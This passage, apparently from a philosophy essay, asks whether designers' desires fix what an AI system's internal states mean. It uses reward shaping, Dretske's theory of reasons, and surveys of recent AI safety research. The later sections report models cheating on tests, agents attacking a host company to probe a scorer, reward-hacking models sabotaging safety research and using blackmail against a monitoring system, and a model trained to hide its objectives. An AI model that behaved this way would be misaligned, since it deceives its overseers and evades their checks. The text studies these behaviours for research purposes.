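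Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of extra payment that avoids this problem. The engineers assign a number, Φ(s), to each situation s. This is called its potential. When the robot moves from s to s′, they add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to its reward, where γ is the usual factor for delayed rewards. The robot gains something when it moves to a situation with a higher potential and loses it again if it goes back.

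To try this on the vacuum cleaner, suppose it can be in the hallway, in front of the dock or docked, and docking ends the run. As before, it receives +10 for docking and −1 for any other move, and γ is 0.9. The engineers choose potentials of 2 for the hallway, 5 for the spot in front of the dock and 0 for the dock. In the table, a move's value is the total future reward if the robot makes that move and then always makes the best move available.

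| Move | Old reward | Extra payment | New reward | Old value | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the hallway to the front of the dock | −1 | +2.5 | +1.5 | 8 | 6 |
| Stay in the hallway | −1 | −0.2 | −1.2 | 6.2 | 4.2 |
| From the front of the dock into it | +10 | −5 | +5 | 10 | 5 |
| From the front of the dock to the hallway | −1 | −3.2 | −4.2 | 6.2 | 1.2 |

Both moves from the hallway have lost 2 points of value, and both moves from the front of the dock have lost 5. These amounts are the potentials of the places where the moves start. Since all moves from the same place lose the same amount, the best move from each place is still the best.

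The same thing happens whatever potentials the engineers choose. When each move has a definite result, the value of the best course of action satisfies

Q(s,a) = R + γ max Q(s′,a′)

where "max" picks the best next action. If we subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and also add and subtract γΦ(s′) on the right, we get

Q(s,a) − Φ(s) = [R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γ max[Q(s′,a′) − Φ(s′)]

The first bracket on the right is the new reward, so the equation has the same form as before, with each old value reduced by the potential of its situation.

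A simple bonus can change the best policy. If the engineers added 5 points each time the robot drove from the hallway to the front of the dock, then from the hallway, going back and forth forever would be worth about 16.3 and docking only 13, so the best policy would never dock. Ng and colleagues also proved that any extra reward that doesn't come from potentials may change the best policy unless we know more about the environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends this result to cases where we have some knowledge of how the environment works.

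The reward of 1.5 points for driving up to the dock doesn't express a desire of the engineers, who would get nothing from a robot that sat in front of the dock with a flat battery. The robot gets those points for reaching the spot in front of the dock even if someone has taken the dock away. So if a single reward could fix content, the state that makes the robot drive left towards the dock would seem to be about that spot rather than the dock.

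The worry disappears if we look at the total reward. Suppose someone removes the dock but the added rewards continue. Driving to where the dock used to be and staying in the hallway are then both worth −12, whereas without the added rewards both would be worth −10. In either case, driving left is better than staying only if there is a dock to reach. The state is therefore about the dock with or without the added rewards, which is also what we would conclude from the engineers' aim.

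This example also shows that we can't work out a unique reward function from a robot's best behaviour. The engineers could have used any potentials they liked, so infinitely many reward functions favour the same policy. Ortega (2026), in *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, finds a similar limit in a special case where a change in an agent's behaviour is exactly an update on new evidence. The change determines the relative strength of the incentives within each context, but not the absolute size of the rewards.

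*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) makes it look even harder to say what a robot is after. Suppose one robot vacuum cleaner receives the extra rewards as well as the original ones, and all its estimates start at 0. A second receives only the original rewards, but its estimates start at the potentials, which are 2 for moves from the hallway and 5 for moves from the front of the dock. When each robot drives from the hallway to the front of the dock, the error in the first robot's estimate is 1.5 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1.5, and the error in the second's is −1 + 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 1.5.

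Wiewiora proves that two such learners always make the same corrections if they have the same experiences. If each learner chooses actions based on the differences between its own estimates, as almost all such programs do, one will also be as likely as the other to take any given action.

The two robots learn and act alike, although the engineers put the numbers in different places. We might say that the first robot likes being in front of the dock, which is something like a desire, and that the second expects something good to happen there, which is something like a belief. An interpretivist would deny that where the numbers are put makes one robot want something that the other doesn't. The engineers' aim doesn't distinguish the robots either, since in both cases the engineers wanted the robot to dock and gave it a hint about how to get there. Even if there is a fact about whether the robots'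 states represent the dock, there may be no fact about how much of their behaviour comes from beliefs and how much from desires.

### Tests that models can cheat on

Recent AI systems show how much can depend on the difference between what people want and what a score counts. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement.

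The model's behaviour was the same on both ways of counting, but one counted getting the result as success, while the other required getting it within the rules, as the evaluators wanted. These were test scores, not rewards in training, so we can't infer from them what any of the model's internal states mean. But anyone who explains content in terms of success has to specify which standard of success they are using, and here the choice changes the score by a factor of more than 20.

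In July, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's scorer worked. If this is right, some of the states that guided them were presumably about the scorer. It's hard to see how D could make those states about the scorer. The testers wanted the agents to solve the tasks honestly, and the attack wouldn't have fulfilled that desire whatever the scorer was like.

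What the tests rewarded might not explain the content of those states either, because an agent may learn goals that match neither the reward nor the engineers' aim. The online essay *Reward Function Design* distinguishes this possibility from a badly written reward.

### Reward as evidence of a hidden target

So far we have had to choose between the engineers' aim and the reward they wrote. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' idea that a reward is an observation suggests a way to keep both, and philosophers have begun to consider something similar for people and animals. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, begins with the puzzle that reward is supposed to be both a simple signal that drives learning and what the agent is ultimately trying to get, yet it is hard to find one thing in us that is both.

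Pleasant tastes and bodily pain might be the signals that drive human learning. But if people were ultimately after such signals, the best possible life would be one spent pressing a button that produced the pleasant ones, and most of us don't think it would be. Goals such as proving a theorem or seeing one's children flourish are better candidates. These goals are much more sophisticated than the signals, and people have to acquire them somehow. If people learn them, we need to know what that learning was aimed at.

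De Font-Reaulx's solution is to treat the signal as evidence about a hidden quantity, called basic value, which the mind tries to estimate and increase. Similarly, a pattern of light on the retina helps us judge how far away a tree is, but our judgement is about the tree's distance, not the retina.

In the formal version, a hidden parameter, θ, determines the basic value of each move. The agent can't observe θ, but every move produces an observation that is more likely under some values of θ than others. The agent starts with a probability for each possible value of θ, revises these probabilities as it gathers evidence, and uses them to estimate the value of its options. Standard reinforcement learning is a special case in which the signal is itself the target. Even the ordinary update formula can lead to the right estimates, under certain assumptions, if the signal is correct on average.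 But if the target is healthy eating and the signal is sweetness, the evidence is systematically misleading, and the agent may never find out what is valuable.

An agent of this kind would have no reason to tamper with its own reward signal, because the signal would then no longer be good evidence about the target.

De Font-Reaulx is mainly concerned with natural agents, but notes a resemblance to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an approach to designing robots that some of the researchers behind inverse reward design had proposed a year earlier. In that approach, a person and a robot both work towards what the person wants, but at first only the person knows what that is, so the robot has to learn it from what she does. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) suggest that a machine could also ask its designer to choose between reward functions,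 and use each answer to revise its estimate of what she wants.

A machine that worked like this could represent its engineers' aim without that aim fixing what its beliefs are about. Similarly, a detective may have beliefs about what a suspect wants, but the suspect's desires don't determine what those beliefs mean.

Suppose Alice has a rival who wants a robot to drive into lava so that she can test its armour. The rival forgets to mention lava, writes the same reward as Alice and trains an identical robot on the same map. Both robots treat the reward as evidence of what their designers want, and both start out 90 per cent confident that their designers dislike lava. Since there was no lava in training, the reward gives them no reason to revise that estimate. Both robots therefore still believe that their designers probably dislike lava, which is true of Alice but false of her rival.

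The designers' desires determine whether these estimates are accurate, as the weather does for a forecast, but not what the estimates are about. Under D, by contrast, a state that made both robots turn away from the lava would mean something different in each, as B did in the two mushroom robots.

D would also let Alice's aim give content to Rob's states even if Rob couldn't represent anything like that aim. By contrast, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their method needs the robot's range of possible aims to include something close to the true one. If Rob could only consider rewards based on how red, green or blue each square was, probably no combination would match what Alice wants.

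It is still unclear what makes Rob's estimate an estimate of Alice's aim. In the program, it is a set of numbers, and calling them w\* doesn't make them about her. If they are about her only because the programmers treat them that way, their content is derived. As another reason for caution, de Font-Reaulx describes Kurt, who might organise his whole life around holiness. We could explain Kurt's psychology even if nothing were holy. Likewise, a machine could pursue a hidden target that isn't what its engineers want.

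The case for saying that Rob represents Alice's aim would be stronger if Rob asked her about unfamiliar terrain, changed its route when she answered and ignored a faulty reward signal once it had discovered the fault. An interpretivist could then reasonably say that Rob wants to do what Alice wants. If so, under principle R, the state that makes Rob drive on could get the meaning "the next square is safe to cross" from Rob's own desire rather than from Alice.

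## Whether content fixed by the engineers explains what the machine does

We often explain what people do by what they believe. Mary left her plate alone because she believed the food was poisoned. If the mushroom robot's state B means "edible" because of the engineers' desires, it is hard to see how we could explain its picking in the same way, by saying that it took the item for an edible mushroom. The engineers may be miles away and thinking about something else, so the meaning B gets from them seems to have nothing to do with the movement of the robot's arm.

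### The soprano and the glass

As *Dretske and the causality of reasons* relates, Dretske raised the general problem with the example of a soprano whose high notes shatter a glass. The meaning of her words has nothing to do with it, since the glass would still break if she sang nonsense at the same pitch. Dretske thought beliefs had to be different, because there would be little point in having them if they didn't help to make us act. He held that any theory on which meaning is causally irrelevant "can be rejected at the outset".

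What a state means depends on its relations to other things, but only its own physical properties seem able to move a muscle or a motor. *It Is What You Think* quotes Dretske's comparison with a brick that breaks a window. The brick's weight and speed explain the damage, but its having come from a factory in Hoboken does not. Principle D makes B's meaning look much like the brick's place of origin, because the robot's motors respond to the numbers in its network, and the engineers' desires are not among those numbers.

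Dretske once claimed that people can respond to the meaning of a symbol, while animals and machines can respond only to the symbol itself. Beckermann answers in *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen* that a symbol doesn't affect people just by having a meaning either. For example, a warning in Finnish won't stop a walker who knows no Finnish. So we first need to know how the meaning of a state could help explain anyone's behaviour.

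### Triggering and structuring causes

Dretske's solution begins by distinguishing triggering causes from structuring causes. *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* illustrates the distinction with a computer mouse that moves a cursor. The movement of the mouse is the triggering cause, because it starts the process. The computer's hardware and programming are structuring causes, because they explain why moving the mouse moves the cursor rather than doing something else.

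Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, explains the same distinction with a thermostat that turns on a heater when the temperature falls below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The fall in temperature is the triggering cause. The structuring cause is whatever someone did to connect the thermostat to the heater rather than, say, to the washing machine.

According to Dretske, when we explain behaviour by someone's reasons, we give a structuring cause, which explains why an internal state leads to that behaviour. For the bird that learned to eat red pellets, a pellet triggers each peck. But Butlin notes that the bird's visual state leads to pecking partly because of its correlation with pellets, and the state's content rests on that correlation. The meaning of the soprano's words, by contrast, does not help explain why her singing shatters the glass.

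Ludwig objects that the content itself still doesn't explain the behavior. On Dretske's account, the bird's state represents pellets only once it has come to cause pecking, so its representing pellets can't be why it came to cause pecking. The earlier correlation explains that. One could reply that mentioning the content is a way of pointing to the correlation, but Ludwig asks why we wouldn't then just mention the correlation.

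This objection is at least as damaging to D. According to D, B means "edible" partly because B makes the robot pick things, so the fact that B means "edible" can't explain why B makes the robot pick things. Dretske can at least say that the correlation with pellets affected the bird while it was learning. The engineers' desires affected the robot only through the reward function they wrote.

### Two robots that differ only in what their makers wanted

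The team that built one of the two mushroom robots wants edible mushrooms, and the team that built the other wants items that will pass the scanner at a trade fair. If both networks started with the same weights and had exactly the same training, they would be identical inside.

When each robot picks an inedible lookalike, the designer-desire thesis implies that B is false in the first robot and true in the second. On this view, only the first robot believes the lookalike is edible. Both robots pick it, so that belief does not seem to explain the first robot's choice. If the teams had wanted each other's outcomes and done everything else the same, both robots would have moved exactly as they did.

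People can also do the same thing because of different beliefs. One woman picks a mushroom because she thinks it is edible, and another picks one like it because she thinks it will win a prize at a show. If we tell them both that the mushrooms are poisonous, the first will probably throw hers away and the second will keep hers. No such test could tell the robots apart, because they would respond in the same way to anything we did. We couldn't find a difference by opening them up either.

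### Thoughts about water

A defender of D can point out that identical behaviour doesn't always mean identical content. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is XYZ, a substance that looks and tastes like water but isn't H₂O. A thirsty man on Earth reaches for a glass, and so does his double on Twin Earth. Many philosophers conclude that the first man's thought is about water and the second man's is about XYZ, although both men move in the same way. Yet few of these philosophers deny that beliefs about water sometimes explain why people drink.

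This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a difference in content must produce a difference in movement. But the men on the two planets have different histories. Water has quenched the first man's thirst all his life and is part of the reason he reaches for a glass, while XYZ has done the same for his double. If Dretske is right about structuring causes, their thoughts differ in content because different things shaped their behaviour.

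The robots have dealt with the same kinds of mushroom and the same scanner. Their histories differ only in what the engineers were thinking, and those thoughts reached the networks through identical reward functions. So Twin Earth shows that content can depend on a believer's surroundings and still be useful in explanations, but not that this holds for every fact about the surroundings, including the private wishes of the people who built the believer.

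### What the engineers' desires do explain

The defender could reply that the engineers' desires are structuring causes, since they are part of the reason training connected B to picking. If we ask why B makes the first robot pick things, we can correctly mention what its team wanted.

The duplicates don't refute this. Suppose two gardeners wire identical thermostats to identical heaters, one to keep her orchids alive and the other to dry his washing. Both heaters come on at the same temperature, but the gardeners wired them that way for different reasons. The two mushroom robots likewise behave alike but have different explanations in their pasts.

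We don't need to suppose that the first gardener's thermostat believes anything about orchids. Her desire explains what she did with the wires, and the wires explain what the thermostat does now. Likewise, we don't need to say what B means to fully explain how the engineers' desire led to a robot that picks mushrooms. D adds that B means "edible", but this doesn't explain any step in that process.

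Ludwig's other objections to Dretske also bear on this reply. He asks us to imagine someone who has existed for five minutes. He thinks we would still explain her behaviour by her reasons, and concludes that reasons can't be facts about a distant past. Anyone who agrees with Davidson that Swampman would have no thoughts won't be persuaded. But if Ludwig is right, facts about what other people wanted before she existed would be even less suitable as her reasons.

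He also points out that a belief can lead someone to do many things, and explaining how a state came to cause one movement doesn't explain the others. Suppose the restaurant updates the robot so that B also makes it photograph whatever is in front of it, because the chef wants pictures for the menu. The engineers' desires would explain why B leads to picking, but not why it leads to photographs.

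### Explaining success instead of movement

Perhaps we should stop looking for causes of movement. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* argues that a reason can help to explain an action without causing it in Dretske's sense. Its example is a man who is about to cycle to a friend's house when his wife asks him to post a letter. If a judge asks why he posted it, he can mention that he was on his way to see his friend, although he posted it to please his wife. The example helps D less than it might seem to. If the man had stayed at home, his wife wouldn't have asked him, so his trip made a difference to what he did, whereas the engineers' desires make no difference to what the two robots do.

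The engineers' desires do affect whether the robots succeed. Suppose each robot spends an afternoon in the wood, where it picks 50 lookalikes and drops 30 edible mushrooms on the way to its basket. The first team counts 80 failures. The second counts only the 30 dropped mushrooms, because it is happy with the lookalikes, which pass the scanner. The robots make the same movements with different results, and the meanings that D gives to B fit those results.

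These meanings can also help the first team find out what went wrong. If B means "edible", it was false about the lookalikes and true about the mushrooms that the robot dropped. So the team should train the robot on lookalikes to prevent the first kind of failure and repair its gripper to prevent the second. This is close to the requirement in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* that content should explain how a system's parts contribute to its tasks.

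This is the most promising way to defend D, but it has two problems. According to D, B is false about a lookalike because picking the lookalike doesn't give the engineers what they want. So saying that the robot let the engineers down because B was false explains hardly anything. The informative part of the explanation is that the lookalikes trigger B and are not edible, which we could say without ascribing any belief to the robot.

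The second problem is that the explanation depends on the task, regardless of who set it. A food inspector who had never heard of the engineers could count the same 80 failures and recommend the same repairs. If the robot were sold to the museum, or moved as the vending machine was to Panama, we would count failures by the new owner's standard. The defender can therefore still use the content "edible" to explain how well the robot does a certain job, but the engineers' desires matter only because they are one way of specifying the job.

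### Experiments that change the stated purpose

Nobody has built the two mushroom robots, but researchers have run related experiments on language models. They keep the training answers or rewards the same and change what the prompt says about the purpose of the task.

The background to these experiments is the surprising result that models trained to write insecure code may go on to praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study that discovered it also trained models on conversations in which the user asked for insecure code for educational purposes, and found no emergent misalignment in those models.

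Two papers from October 2025, both called *Inoculation Prompting*, turned this into a method. In one experiment, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen-2-7B, on programming problems. Every answer in the training set was a cheat that hard-coded the expected value to pass the one test shown in the prompt. In some runs, they added an instruction to write code that works on that test and fails on everything else. They then removed the instruction and gave the model new problems, with two hidden tests for each.

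The models trained with such instructions cheated less and solved more problems than those trained without them. With two of the four instructions tried, the model did better than before training, although all its training examples were cheats. Four instructions unrelated to cheating worked much worse, so adding just any sentence was not enough. Wichers and colleagues found similar effects for flattery, abusive language and a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. In four of the five cases they examined, instructions that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training also tended to be better at preventing the model from learning it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90.

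Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in the other *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without any added instruction, the model learned to do both. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", it later answered other questions in English, but still often in capitals.

They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training changes the model less. In a simplified case, the model makes a single choice between languages, and the correct choice is Spanish. Standard training of this kind pushes the model towards Spanish with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model already gives to Spanish. If the model would choose Spanish 1 per cent of the time without the instruction and 90 per cent of the time with it, the instruction reduces the push from 0.99 to 0.1.

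These experiments use supervised learning, in which the model learns to imitate given answers and there is no reward function. The closest match to the engineers' case is a reinforcement learning study of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task. MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published it in November 2025, and *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports the study's main results. Models that learned to hack programming tests went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. When the training prompt described hacking as acceptable, models still learned to hack but did not become more broadly misaligned.

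Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with another model, Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it five times under each kind of prompt. The training used 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so the model could pass only by cheating. They measured misalignment by averaging ten scores, including how often the model used blackmail to stop a new monitoring system and how often it framed a colleague for breaking financial rules. Models that learned to hack under the ordinary prompt scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Those told that hacking was acceptable scored about as low as models that had never learned to hack.

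Other researchers' results are less consistent. Jose and Stastny mention a UK AI Security Institute replication in which such prompts had no measurable benefit. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models hacked nearly every time during reinforcement learning when the prompt included a sentence about passing the test, and almost never once it was removed. Dubiński and colleagues found that misaligned behaviour can return when a later prompt resembles the training prompt, even if the later prompt means the opposite. Misaligned behaviour also returned in models trained on insecure code for educational purposes when test questions contained similar cues.

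### Why a stated purpose is not a desire

In these experiments, training with the same rewards had different effects when the model received a different account of what the rewards were for. The model processed this account as part of its input, along with the programming problem, and the account changed what the model learned in the way that any other text might have. The experiments therefore do not support the designer-desire thesis.

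Wichers and colleagues asked in training for code that fails on everything except one test because they wanted a model that wouldn't write such code later. They presumably wanted the same thing from the finished model in the runs without the instruction, so their desires can't explain why the models learned different things. If someone who did want bad code had typed the same instruction, training would have had the same effect.

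To test the influence of desires alone, we would have to keep the prompts, answers and rewards the same and change only what the researchers privately wanted. We already know the model would learn the same things, unless their wishes could reach it some other way. This doesn't refute D, which is a claim about what states mean and makes no prediction about learning. But it means experiments on stated purposes can't support D.

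The experiments bear on the soprano's problem. Tan and colleagues compared an instruction that described the errors in the insecure code with a very similar one that did not mention them, and only the first reduced misalignment. In another experiment, they taught a model to associate the name Alice with capital letters and the name Bob with Spanish. A prompt that relied on such an association had an effect only after the model had learned it. So the effect of the words depended on what the model had learned to connect with them, as the effect of a Finnish warning depends on what the walker has learned.

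We can't safely conclude that the models understand what they are told. Wichers and colleagues found that changing "behave" to "respond" in one instruction made it much less effective. Dubiński and colleagues' result about opposite meanings also suggests that a model may react to a sentence's form as well as its meaning.

### What a model has learned about its graders

Engineers might instead try to teach a model the purpose of its rewards before training begins. Jose and Stastny used other models to help write some 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a way for developers to find and fix weaknesses, and trained Llama-3.3-70B on them. Afterwards the model spoke well of reward hacking, defended this opinion in debate, and judged its own cheating more favourably. By these measures, it seemed to believe the documents.

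If it did, we might expect the belief to have the same effect as the prompt. But when the model then learned to hack during reinforcement learning, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on misalignment, higher than in any run on the original model with an ordinary prompt. Some of this misalignment preceded reinforcement learning. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents may have strengthened an existing link between hacking and bad behaviour.

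A second set of documents, which linked reward hacking to judging actions by their consequences, did shape later learning. After learning to hack, a model trained on these documents gave more answers to ethical questions that judged actions by their consequences. Jose and Stastny used only one base model, and larger sets of documents might have had more effect. Still, their results show that we can't reliably predict how a model will learn from its rewards based on its statements about what they are for.

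Other researchers have tried to find out what a model has learned about its graders when the model hides it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues set up a game in which investigators had to discover a model's objective. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes how the model first acquired 52 false beliefs about reward models, the programs that score answers during training. One was that they give recipes higher marks for including chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. Further training then taught the model to hide these beliefs.

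*Diff Mining* looks for the effects of such training in the scores a model gives to possible next words. The words it picked out included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that featured in another of the false beliefs. "AI" also appeared several times, which fits the common theme of the 52 beliefs. This evidence comes from the model's output, so it doesn't identify an internal state that represents what reward models like, and the model might just tend to put chocolate in things.

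Even if researchers found such a state, it would be hard to derive the right content for it from D. The model's trainers wanted it to act on a false belief, so a recipe with unnecessary chocolate gave them what they wanted whether or not reward models like chocolate. A better test of whether the state is about reward models would be to tell the model that reward models now penalize chocolate and see whether it leaves the chocolate out, because the result wouldn't depend on what the trainers had wanted.
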